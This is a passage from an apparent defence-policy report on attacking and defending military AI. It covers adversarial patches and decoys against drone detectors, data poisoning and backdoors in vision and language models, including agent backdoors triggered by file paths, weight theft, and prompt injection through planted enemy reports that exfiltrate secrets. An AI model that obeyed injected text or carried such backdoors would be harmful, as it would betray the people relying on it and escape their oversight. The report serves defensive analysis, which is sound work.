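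Long and colleagues then put a 1.2-metre foam board on car roofs and flew commercial drones around them. The patches worked at distances from about 10 to 100 metres and from every side, provided the car's heading was within 50 or 60 degrees of the camera's. They present the outdoor results mainly as example pictures and working ranges, so it is hard to tell how often the patch failed inside those ranges. Their formula for surface temperature also implies that, without sunlight, every colour settles at air temperature and the infrared pattern vanishes. The board should therefore be of little use at night, when a force relies most on infrared.

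Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, tried to remove that dependence. Their team, mostly from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, builds a patch from materials that differ in emissivity, which is how readily a surface gives off heat. The heat radiated from each square metre is

j = εσT⁴

where ε now stands for emissivity, σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature. Coated aluminium has an emissivity of about 0.15 and some ceramics about 0.90. At the same temperature the ceramic radiates six times as much, whether the day is hot or cold, so the pattern survives changes in the weather. The patch hid 54 to 59 percent of vehicles across simulated snow, desert and night-time city scenes, compared with 15 to 21 percent for an earlier method. All of this happened in simulation, and the Australian strips are a reminder of how much can be lost outdoors.

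The same tests suggest that defenders benefit from keeping their detector secret. A patch designed for YOLOv11, the newest detector tested, hid 74 percent of vehicles from it, while patches designed for the four older detectors hid only 36 to 41 percent. This benefit is much larger than RAND found with its tiny photographs, and it is a reason to change models from time to time.

Radar has changed less. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes collected along a flight path, and people find these pictures hard to read, which makes military users more dependent on AI. An attacker can add bright spots to the picture with corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send the signal straight back. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, calculated where to put four reflectors so that a known model misclassified the target 69.1 percent of the time, without knowing the radar's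 viewing angle in advance. They noted that nobody had yet demonstrated such an attack on a real radar.

Researchers who develop these attacks acknowledge the gap between simulation and the field. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) presents a new vehicle camouflage partly because existing ones perform poorly in the physical world. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports "real-world" tests on 1:24 scale model cars. A model car five metres away looks as big as a real one at 120 metres, but there is no haze, dust or engine vibration to degrade the image.

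The RAND conclusion needs revising in two places. Fooling two kinds of camera with one object now looks feasible, at least by day, and "high knowledge requirements" are less of an obstacle in a war in which both sides regularly recover each other's drones. RAND's point about distance has held up better. With the same camera, a 1.2-metre-wide pattern that only just works at 100 metres would have to be 12 metres wide, longer than a tank, to work at one kilometre, the average distance at which Ukrainian systems reportedly recognise targets. A sharper camera would make the pattern visible from further away, but it would also show the tank in more detail.

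A drone that flies at its target eventually comes within 100 metres, but by then it has normally locked on. These experiments tested only detection, so they don't show whether a roof pattern could break a lock in the last few seconds, which would be well worth testing.

### Nets, decoys and radar reflectors

A commander can also hide a launcher with an older method, a camouflage net, which requires no knowledge of the enemy's software and works against people as well as models. Adhikari and colleagues point out that a net is slow to put over something as large as an aircraft and may leave the outline visible. A patch is smaller and quicker to lay, but it is so brightly coloured that anyone who looks at the picture will notice it, so it works only if nobody checks the pictures until the model raises an alert.

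Researchers have been trying to make adversarial patterns less conspicuous. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes vehicle patterns that blend into their surroundings and still lower a detector's score. The method does not model the vehicle's shape, its material or a moving viewpoint, which make outdoor use difficult. *VFACamou* (2026) describes similar patterns for clothing that hides people from drones. If such patterns become practical, armies will use detectors to help choose their paint, and the distinction between camouflage and adversarial attacks will largely disappear.

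Decoys instead make the enemy see something that is not there. An attacker can also use the gradient to design one, by raising the model's score instead of lowering it. Often this is unnecessary, because a decent full-size dummy of a launcher looks like a launcher to both people and models, and still will after the enemy changes its software. Once the enemy discovers the trick, though, it can use pictures of the dummy to help train the next version of its model. The RAND study left decoys out, so its reassuring conclusion does not apply to them.

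Simple attacks often work better than sophisticated ones. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues disguised voices from software that identified Chinese speakers with 82 percent accuracy. A carefully computed change to the sound reduced the accuracy to 70 percent, while ordinary static reduced it to 56 percent and recording at a lower sampling rate reduced it to 32 percent. Similarly, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that someone with access to the computers can often attack the software around a model more easily than they can attack the model mathematically.

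Crude methods such as reflectors can quickly lose their effect. When the RAND team added a simulated one-foot reflector to each vehicle in radar images, the model's average precision fell from 57 to 32 percent. After the team retrained the model on images with reflectors, its average precision recovered to 56 percent. The reflectors also marked each vehicle with a bright spot that any analyst would want to investigate.

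### Adversarial training and what it costs

That retraining is a simple case of the best-established defence. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. For each batch of pictures, they run the repeated gradient method to find a harmful change, and then adjust the weights so that the model gives the right answer anyway. In symbols, they look for weights that minimise the average of

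max L(f(x + δ), y), taken over every allowed δ

With ten attack steps per picture, this takes roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training.

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool with the kinds of change it met in training, but may not protect it against other kinds. It also tends to make the model worse at its normal job. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites losses of up to 20 percent in accuracy on clean pictures, and a detector that lost 36 percent of its average precision. When the researchers tried adversarial training with 780 pictures of a street, it was unstable and gave bad results on every test. Armed forces often have no more labelled pictures than that when they face a new front or a new enemy vehicle.

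Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how often the enemy attacks. In the earlier example, the command's model makes 20 errors on a normal day and 240 on a day with an attack. If adversarial training changed these figures to 70 and 90, the command would have 50 more errors on each normal day and 150 fewer on each day with an attack. It would have fewer errors overall if the enemy attacked on more than one day in four. Errors that the enemy chooses do more harm than random ones, which lowers the break-even point.

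Wang and colleagues developed a less demanding substitute. During training, they blacked out everything except the cars and pasted squares of random noise onto them, so that the model would learn to rely on the vehicle and ignore anything on its roof. They later mixed the full pictures back in, because a model trained only on black backgrounds detects cars everywhere. They tested the method in the Australian team's street scene. The table gives average scores for the cars, where 0.5 is the usual threshold for a detection.

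| Detector | No patch | Digital patch designed for the original detector | Digital patch designed for this detector | Printed patch on a real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Retrained on the street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| With the new defence | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The printed patch, designed for the original detector, made a car almost undetectable, with a lower score than in simulation. This result is worse for the defender than anything RAND filmed, but the test used a short range and a fixed camera that the attacker had been able to study. The defence restored most of the score and lowered the score on clean pictures by only 0.04. The loss was larger in a further test with toy cars and motion blur, where the clean score dropped to 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the detector that had only had ordinary retraining.

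### Why so many published defences failed

The last two columns of digital and physical results differ in what the attacker knew. The printed patch came from an attacker who did not know about the defence. Many defences that had looked excellent proved useless against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account.

Often a defence only disrupts the gradient that attackers use to find harmful changes to an image. Compressing the image before the model receives it, for example, rounds off small changes, but it also makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so an attack program that relies on the gradient fails. The harmful changes still exist, and an attacker can find them by replacing the compression step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, or by attacking a substitute model. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven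 depended on disrupting the gradient in ways like this. They broke six completely and the seventh in part.

Researchers test their own defences and can easily stop attacking too soon. Wang and colleagues tested theirs more thoroughly than most. After obtaining the average score of 0.62 in the table, they varied their attack in five ways. Starting the search from a random pattern, instead of from the patch that had beaten the original detector, was enough to lower the average to 0.48. This is just under the detection threshold, so the detector would miss many of the cars that the defence had appeared to recover. An enemy with more time might lower the score further.

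Researchers use a shared benchmark, with a standard set of strong attacks, to test defences against small changes to every pixel. It uses the same kind of tiny photographs as RAND did and allows each pixel to change by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. An early adversarially trained model got about 45 percent right under attack in 2017. By 2024 the best had reached about 74 percent, compared with about 94 percent on clean pictures, and the record has probably risen since. This progress came largely from bigger models and far more training data. The results are little guide to how well a model would handle a patterned board on a lorry, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

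### Randomised smoothing

One family of defences comes with a mathematical proof, so no adaptive attack can break its promise. In randomised smoothing, a program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. Let σ be the strength of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that receive the winning answer. No attacker can then change the result without altering the picture by more than

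R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The distance R is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that the classifier labels 90 percent of the copies "tank". Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The attack on the simple model at the start of this section changed 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each, a distance of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1.0. This is larger than the radius, so the guarantee does not cover that attack.

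A radius of 1.0 at this noise level requires the model to label at least 97.7 percent of all possible noisy copies "tank". The program can only estimate that share from a sample, and to be 99.9 percent sure of it, it needs about 300 copies that are all labeled "tank". For video at 30 frames a second, the model would have to run 9,000 times a second, on a drone whose chip may struggle to run it 30 times a second. The noise also hides much of the picture, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

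Patches fall much further outside the range that smoothing can guarantee. A patch that covers 1 percent of the same picture and changes each of its 100 pixels by 0.5 has a distance of √(100 × 0.5²) = 5. In the street scene, smoothing failed even against a square of random noise on the roof, which cut the average score from 0.91 to 0.46. Other methods give guarantees against patches by covering parts of the picture in turn and checking whether the object appears once the patch is covered. Wang and colleagues note that the main such method for object detection fails against large or multiple patches.

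The proof also shows only that the model's answer will stay the same within the radius, not that the answer is correct. If the model mistook the tank for a lorry in the first place, it will make the same mistake everywhere within the radius.

### Combining sensors

A second kind of sensor forces the enemy to solve a second problem. Paint does nothing to a radar echo, and a reflector does not silence a radio. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the results, and the best rule against hiding is a poor one against decoys. Suppose that a force has three sensors, that an enemy can hide a launcher from each with a chance of 30 percent, and that each raises a false alarm in 2 percent of empty scenes. If the errors are independent, the results are:

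| Rule | Chance of missing the launcher | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 30% | 2% |
| Report if any of the three finds it | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Report if at least two find it | 21.6% | 0.1% |

If a system reports a target when any one sensor detects it, hiding is very difficult, but a decoy has to fool only one sensor. Requiring two sensors to agree makes the system harder to fool with a decoy, but leaves hiding nearly as easy as it would be against a single sensor. A force could use the first rule to decide where to look more closely and the second to decide where to shoot.

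The 2.7 percent chance of a miss under the "any" rule assumes that the sensors fail independently, but the Chinese patches are meant to fool two of them at once. If one board hides a launcher from both the ordinary camera and the infrared camera in 30 percent of cases, the chance of a miss rises to 9 percent, because only the third sensor adds protection. A force therefore gains more from adding radar or radio interception to a camera than from adding another camera.

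Sensors can also fail together without any enemy. Zhang and colleagues studied a fatal 2018 accident involving an experimental Uber car that carried a camera, radar and laser ranging. The software reclassified the person ahead at least six times in under six seconds, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. It never identified that she was crossing the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend a system that keeps a continuous record of each object and adds every new reading to it, even when the sensors give conflicting identifications.

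A cheaper defence suggested for forces with only one camera is to enlarge and shrink each picture and run models suited to the different sizes. An adversarial patch that works at one scale usually fails at others. An attacker who knows about this defence can design a patch that works at several scales, but it will have to be bigger.

### Doubtful inputs and human checks

A system can set aside inputs that look suspicious instead of answering every time. Some programs search for patches and cover them before the detector runs. In the street scene, PAD, one of the best of these programs, raised the average score only from 0.36 to 0.48. In one example, PAD found and covered only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car with the covered patch. Smooth, printable patterns resemble ordinary clutter, such as that on a building site, so a search sensitive enough to catch them all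 would also flag many scenes that contain no patches.

Low scores may still help an operator find targets despite a patch. With a patch designed against it, the retrained detector in the table gave cars an average score of 0.14, far below the threshold. Yet its average precision was still 95 percent, so it scored the cars above nearly everything else in the picture. An operator who lowered the threshold would have recovered most of them with few false alarms. This test covered a single familiar street, and busier scenes will contain more objects with low scores. In the Chinese tests, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced the patch's success only from 71 to 64 percent. An operator would therefore have to lower it further, and someone would have to check the resulting detections.

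People are good at spotting a patch, but they may not be shown the picture it appears in. In RAND's hypothetical system, analysts review what the AI has detected. They can catch decoys this way if they have time, but they never see a launcher that the AI has missed. To find it, they also have to check some of the pictures that the model classified as empty. If they check a random 1 percent of these, and the launcher appears in 200, there is an 87 percent chance that they will see at least one picture of it. If it appears in only 20, the chance is 18 percent. They then have to recognise the launcher, which the newer, natural-looking patterns are meant to prevent.

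Spot checks matter because repair is fast once someone has noticed the problem. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and sending out new software takes hours, but noticing the attack can take any length of time, depending on luck and the number of spot checks. An enemy who has painted a huge pattern around a missile site will not want to repaint it every few days, but a force that often retrains its models and regularly checks what they have rejected can make that necessary.

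## Poisoned data, tampered models and stolen weights

Frequent retraining creates more work for an enemy who paints patterns on vehicles to fool drones, but it also creates more chances to tamper with the model. Each round uses new pictures and code, and produces a new model file that must be sent to every drone. An enemy who can alter any of these can plant a weakness and choose when to use it.

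### A mark that the detector ignores

The crudest form of data poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, which developers usually notice. A backdoor is more useful to an enemy because the model's accuracy stays the same until the trigger appears.

Suppose developers train a detector to find military vehicles in drone video, using 20,000 pictures in which people have drawn a box around every vehicle. An enemy slips in 200 more, showing lorries with a white diamond on the door and no box around them. Whenever the model detects one of these lorries during training, the program counts a false alarm and adjusts the weights to prevent it. The model can fit these pictures, and still find the lorries in thousands of others, by learning that a white diamond means there is no vehicle.

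An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this backdoor. If the test pictures show 5,000 vehicles and none has the diamond, the score is the same as before. Even if five had it and the detector missed them all, the score would drop by only about 0.1 percentage points. Because the enemy chose the mark first and fitted the model to it, the mark can also be much plainer than an adversarial patch, and a crew could stencil it on in a minute.

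The enemy's main difficulty is getting marked lorries into the training set without boxes around them. Posting photographs of them online achieves nothing if the developers' staff label them correctly, because the model then learns that lorries with diamonds are lorries. The enemy needs a helper in the labelling firm or access to its files. The attack may be easier when developers save labour by letting the current model draw the boxes and asking people to correct them. A vehicle that the current model misses because of a patch can then enter the next training set as empty ground, without an insider's help.

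One remedy is to have people relabel a random sample from scratch. If 200 of the pictures are bad, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only 20 are bad, the chance is 26 percent. The value of such checks therefore depends on how many bad examples an attacker needs.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of language models usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents or on their number.

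The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights). Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the smallest was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

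Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a fixed string of characters) and several hundred random tokens. A model trained on such documents could learn to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the results. A rise of 50 in perplexity meant the text was noticeably garbled.

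Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The table compares the 250 documents with what an attacker would have to supply under the older assumption of 0.1 percent, based on an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model | Training text | Documents at 0.1 percent | Documents that sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | about 7,000 | 250 |
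| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 250 |

Because the number of poisoned documents needed is constant, a larger dataset doesn't add to the attacker's work and makes those documents harder to find. Collecting more data would be a defence if the attacker had to poison a fixed share of the dataset. Planting 155,000 documents takes an organisation and might attract attention, whereas one person could write 250 in a few weeks. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean text.

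The number of poisoned examples also determined the outcome in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The team trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar test in which poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2 percent) produced a success rate above 90 percent. Fine-tuning is probably the greater concern for an armed force that adapts a commercial model to its own reports, since a single insider could add 90 examples.

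The backdoor in this experiment produced a simple behaviour, gibberish, and the team did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In another test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The result also does not show how many poisoned examples it would take to backdoor a vehicle detector, which learns from labelled pictures.

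### Backdoors that survive later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested directly whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1 percent of which was poison. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's web address. The attacker could replace that program at any time without altering the model again.

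In the most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. The victim's own computer supplies such a trigger, so the attacker does not have to deliver it. For a defence ministry, the equivalent might be a folder named after a headquarters. The poisoned documents, such as change logs and manuals, stated the rule as fact in ordinary technical prose.

The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each test request and counted a success if it issued the harmful command at least once. By this measure, the attack worked on 92.7 percent of requests for the largest model, 51.9 percent for the middle one and 13.1 percent for the smallest. The measure favors the attacker, because a result of 92.7 percent over 32 tries is possible even if a single try works only about 8 percent of the time on average. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.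 General ability tests run before the agent training did not reveal the poisoning either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 percent and a clean one scored 58.3 percent.

The attack needed far more than 250 documents. At the lengths Hu and colleagues used, 0.1 percent of the text is about half a million short documents. They also tried smaller amounts, in single runs with a different and weaker trigger, a string of rare punctuation marks. Cutting the amount from 0.1 percent to 2,500 documents lowered the success rate from 20.0 to 1.4 percent. So a few hundred documents can teach a model a simple trick, but a backdoor that makes an agent act after clean training seems to take many more, at least at these model sizes. The success rate rose with model size throughout, and nobody has published the same test on a model as large as those in military use.

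### Provenance, and what a signature proves

Poisoning public data can be cheap. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other US agencies and with Australia, New Zealand and Britain, explains two methods. Many picture datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys a lapsed address can change the picture behind it. Buying enough addresses to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and for one large dataset as little as $60. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself at known times, so an attacker can make edits just before a copy is made, leaving editors no time to undo them. Up to 6.5 percent of the encyclopedia may be vulnerable to this.

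The guidance mainly recommends recording provenance, meaning where each item came from and who has changed it since. These records rely on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different code. A digital signature combines the hash with a key that only the signer has, so that anyone can check who signed the file and whether it has changed. NSA recommends keeping the records in a database that nobody can alter unnoticed, checking its certificate before each training run, and stopping the run if the check fails.

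Hashes protect against the trick with lapsed addresses, provided that the dataset's makers hashed the original pictures, but they don't protect against the white diamond. If a labelling contractor removes the boxes and then signs the files, every later check succeeds, because the signature proves who delivered the data, not that the data were clean. The guidance also advises buyers to ask model vendors to certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data, but a vendor can honestly certify this even if the model has an undiscovered backdoor. Provenance records are most useful after poisoning is discovered, when they show which other datasets the contractor handled and which models were trained on them.

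Two other pieces of the advice look weak. NSA suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples, but in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and was just as vulnerable. Training on clean data after the poisoned data did weaken a backdoor, so the order of the data may matter more than the ratio of clean to poisoned samples. The guidance also says that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to be natural drift, and abrupt ones an attack. But an enemy who reads the guidance can poison the data slowly, and a well-made backdoor does not affect anything that routine monitoring measures.

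*AI Forge*, a research plan from DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency) and two civilian partners, calls guaranteeing data integrity "likely intractable" for models trained on internet-scale data. It therefore asks researchers for ways to limit how much any part of the data can influence a model, and for tests that detect a backdoor's effects even if nobody can find the poisoned files.

A simple way to limit any one supplier's influence is to divide the pictures by supplier into five groups, train a detector on each and take a majority vote. A supplier who poisons its own pictures then controls only one vote in five. However, each detector learns from a fifth of the data, and the drone has to run all five.

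DARPA's pessimism applies less to small datasets. One person spending 30 seconds on each picture can check 20,000 in about 167 hours, or four working weeks, and a second person can repeat the check independently. But developers often start from a general vision model that someone else trained on web pictures. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a backdoor that is hidden in such a model until fine-tuning activates it. A force could therefore check all its own pictures, test the general model as delivered, and still field a detector with a backdoor.

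### Files, chips and updates

After training, the model is stored as a file, and some common file formats can hold program instructions as well as weights. Opening such a file runs the instructions, so an attacker who replaces one on a download site can take over the computer of a developer who opens it. Developers can avoid this by using formats that store only numbers and by opening unfamiliar files on an isolated machine, but neither precaution protects them from a backdoor in the weights.

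Someone with access to the file can also change the weights, either by training the model a little further to add a backdoor or by simply damaging them. In a standard 32-bit format, flipping one bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which may be enough to make the model useless. A hash check catches both kinds of change in the stored file but not changes made in the computer's memory after loading, so a system that runs for weeks should repeat the check on the weights in memory.

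Even if a model's file has not been tampered with, the model can give wrong answers or leak its weights when it runs on a compromised chip. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from AI companies, calls for AI chips that run only signed code and protect their own memory even if an enemy controls the rest of the computer. It finds that current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor for part of this protection, and commercial suppliers do not design against physical attack, which a drone faces once it comes down behind enemy lines. New chip features take years to develop. In the meantime, buyers can inspect samples for counterfeits and use more than one supplier, although inspection is more likely to find a crude fake than a subtle change to one batch.

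Updates are attractive to an attacker because one bad file can reach every drone within hours. Devices should accept only signed updates, but the signature on an old version stays valid, so an attacker could reinstall that version to bring back a weakness the force has since repaired. Devices also need to refuse versions older than the one they have. Neither rule stops an attacker who works inside the supplier and can sign files.

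DARPA's plan includes some of the following measures, which cover the whole path from data to deployment.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Component inventory: a list of every dataset, base model, software library and chip | Which systems contain a part that proves to be bad, or that descends from a Chinese model barred by US rules | Parts that the supplier did not declare, and flaws that nobody has found |
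| Isolated training environment | That outsiders had no network route to the data or code during training | Insiders, and poison that came in with the data |
| Repeating the training and comparing the results | Whether someone interfered with the original run | Poisoned data, which both runs share |
| Behavioural comparison: running the old and new versions on the same inputs | What an update has changed | A trigger that is not among the inputs, and a backdoor that both versions have |

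### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A tester who has the weights can look for the backdoor directly. For an image model, a program uses the gradient to search for the smallest pattern that makes the detector miss vehicles in almost any picture. That pattern is usually fairly large in a clean model but much smaller in a model with a backdoor, where it resembles the white diamond. The tester can detect the backdoor from this difference in size.

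The search finds only the kind of trigger it looks for. A search for small patterns will miss a trigger such as two lorries parked at right angles or a slight tint over the whole picture. Clean models also have weak spots, so the search raises some false alarms. Language models are harder to search because a program cannot change a word by a tiny amount as it can a pixel. Trying every string is impractical, since 100 possible characters give 10²⁰ strings of ten characters. The trigger that worked best for Hu and colleagues looked like an ordinary file path, so a tester could have come across it without suspecting anything.

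A force can also fine-tune a suspect model on data it trusts to try to erase any backdoor. This needs few resources and may help, but the agents' backdoor survived three rounds of clean training. Hu and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's commands before they run is the more practical defence. For the vehicle detector, the equivalent defences are a radar, which the white diamond does not affect, and spot checks of pictures the model has labelled empty.

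### What a thief gains

An enemy who steals a model's weights has a copy that the owner cannot revoke. If the model recognizes targets, the enemy can use the copy to design patches and decoys against it in private. Stealing a large language model also gives the enemy an expensive product almost free. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The enemy can run the stolen language model without the vendor's monitoring and train away its refusals. NSA warns that attackers can sometimes reconstruct parts of the training data from a model's answers, so a model trained on secret reports needs the same protection as the reports.

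The RAND team listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, based on interviews with 32 experts and a review of past attacks. It also defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Login with a second factor, regular software updates |
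| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight layers |

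The levels summarise expert opinion, not test results. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed widely on the top two. Some held that level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024, but Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

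The companies that supply armed forces are well short of that. The Financial Times reported on 4 December that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, according to two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The Pentagon's copies of their models may be much safer on a classified network. But a thief will target the least protected copy, probably the company's own, which will be nearly as useful if the military version differs little from it.

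Level 4's limit on outgoing data works because large models take a long time to copy. If a model takes up one terabyte and its server can send out only one megabyte a second, copying the weights takes more than 11 days, which gives guards time to notice. The same connection can still carry text answers to thousands of users. The limit gives less protection to small models. A drone's detector might take up only 50 megabytes, which could be copied in 50 seconds at the same rate.

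Attackers can copy a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, including GPT, Gemini and Grok, whose makers also supply the Pentagon's staff portal. A vendor can limit how many questions each customer asks, but a determined buyer can open many accounts. Methods are even harder to protect because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, some can be passed on in a short conversation.

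RAND's levels are also designed for a model on a guarded server, so they don't cover the small models on drones that fly into enemy territory. Encrypting the weights slows down an enemy who recovers a drone, but the drone must carry the key to run the model, and a well-equipped laboratory may be able to extract it. A chip that erases the key when someone opens the case makes this harder. The force that lost the drone can also make the stolen copy less useful by switching to a different detector, since adversarial patches designed for one detector tend to work less well on another.

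## Language models and agents that read hostile text

In a prompt injection attack, an enemy places text in material that a language model reads, so that the model treats it as an instruction. This lets the enemy misuse an AI staff assistant without obtaining its weights or tampering with its training data. Intelligence staff are especially exposed because so much of their work consists of reading what the enemy wrote.

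### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens. When an analyst asks an assistant to summarise a report, the software around the model joins the developer's standing rules, the analyst's request and the report's text into one sequence and marks where each part begins. The model then predicts the next token, and any token in the sequence can influence that prediction.

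Developers train models to treat text after a user marker as instructions to follow and text after a document marker only as material to work on. Models learn this distinction from examples and store it in their weights, just as a classifier learns to recognise a tank, so a passage unlike the training examples may defeat it. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) traces the weakness to the models' origins as next-token predictors, which were not designed to tell trusted instructions from other text.

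Databases once had a similar weakness. A visitor to a website could type a command into the box meant for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that language models do not separate commands from other text in this way, and that the weakness may never be fully fixed.

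### A planted report on a river crossing

Suppose an analyst asks an AI assistant to summarise 40 reports about a river crossing before a brigade moves. The enemy wrote one of them and left it on a laptop that it expected to lose. Most of the report is plausible and dull, but one passage that the analyst is unlikely to notice contains instructions for any language model that reads it. The damage depends mainly on what the assistant can do. Each row of the table adds one ability to those above it.

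| Ability | What the passage could cause | What may still protect the brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | A summary that omits the enemy's new guns near the bridge | An analyst who opens the original reports |
| Search other files | Unrelated secrets, such as unit positions, copied into the summary | Only cleared staff see the summary, unless someone forwards it |
| Send messages | Those secrets sent to an address that the enemy can read | A fixed list of recipients, or a network with no route out |
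| Write and run code | Altered files, or a copy of the passage left in shared notes for other assistants to read | An isolated machine, and changes that staff can reverse |

The third row marks the largest increase in risk to secrecy. An assistant that reads untrusted text, has access to secrets and can send messages out gives an attacker everything needed to steal those secrets. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. An intelligence assistant can hardly work without hostile text or secret files, so the outside channel is usually the one to remove.

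Researchers at the firm Aim Security demonstrated this kind of theft on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial office assistant, and disclosed it in June 2025. A single email could make Copilot send out internal data when its user later asked about something else, even if the user never clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

The fourth row matters more as agents begin to work in groups. DARPA warns that an agent under enemy control could feed false information to its peers, and it wants protocols that keep a group working when some members are hostile. The enemy in the river example has an easier task, because the other assistants only have to read the same notes to be affected.

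Even after testing a planted report on a public model, the enemy seldom knows which assistant will read it or what tools that assistant has. But planting another report takes almost no effort, so the enemy can keep trying.

### Leaks between classification levels

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula set out the classic rules for classified computing for the US Air Force in 1973. A user may not read material above their clearance, and a program may not write secret material into a less secret file. Ordinary software can enforce both rules because every file has a classification label.

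An assistant's output is hard to label because it blends sources. If an assistant writes a paragraph after reading nine unclassified articles and one secret report, no program can reliably identify which sentences depend on the secret report. Even mentioning one bridge and leaving out another could reveal secret information. The safe rule is to label everything the assistant writes with the highest level it has read. Before long, nearly all its output is labeled secret, and staff who need an unclassified version have to clear it by hand. Running a separate assistant for each level, with no shared memory, avoids this problem, but then no assistant can compare the secret report with the press.

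DARPA lists accidental leakage and the mixing of data across classification levels among the problems its containment research should solve. There will also soon be more boundaries to protect. According to Harper, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference in September that frontier models will go onto special access programmes as well as the secret and top-secret networks. Special access programmes are compartments that even people with top-secret clearance need separate permission to enter.

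Prompt injection crosses the same boundaries in the other direction. Armed forces routinely copy news, social media posts and captured files up to secret networks, sometimes over a one-way link that physically cannot carry anything back. The link prevents a direct leak, but a passage planted in a document still reaches the secret network, where it can distort summaries or damage files. To steal information, the enemy needs another way out, such as a summary that staff later release to an ally.

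### False reports that contain no instructions
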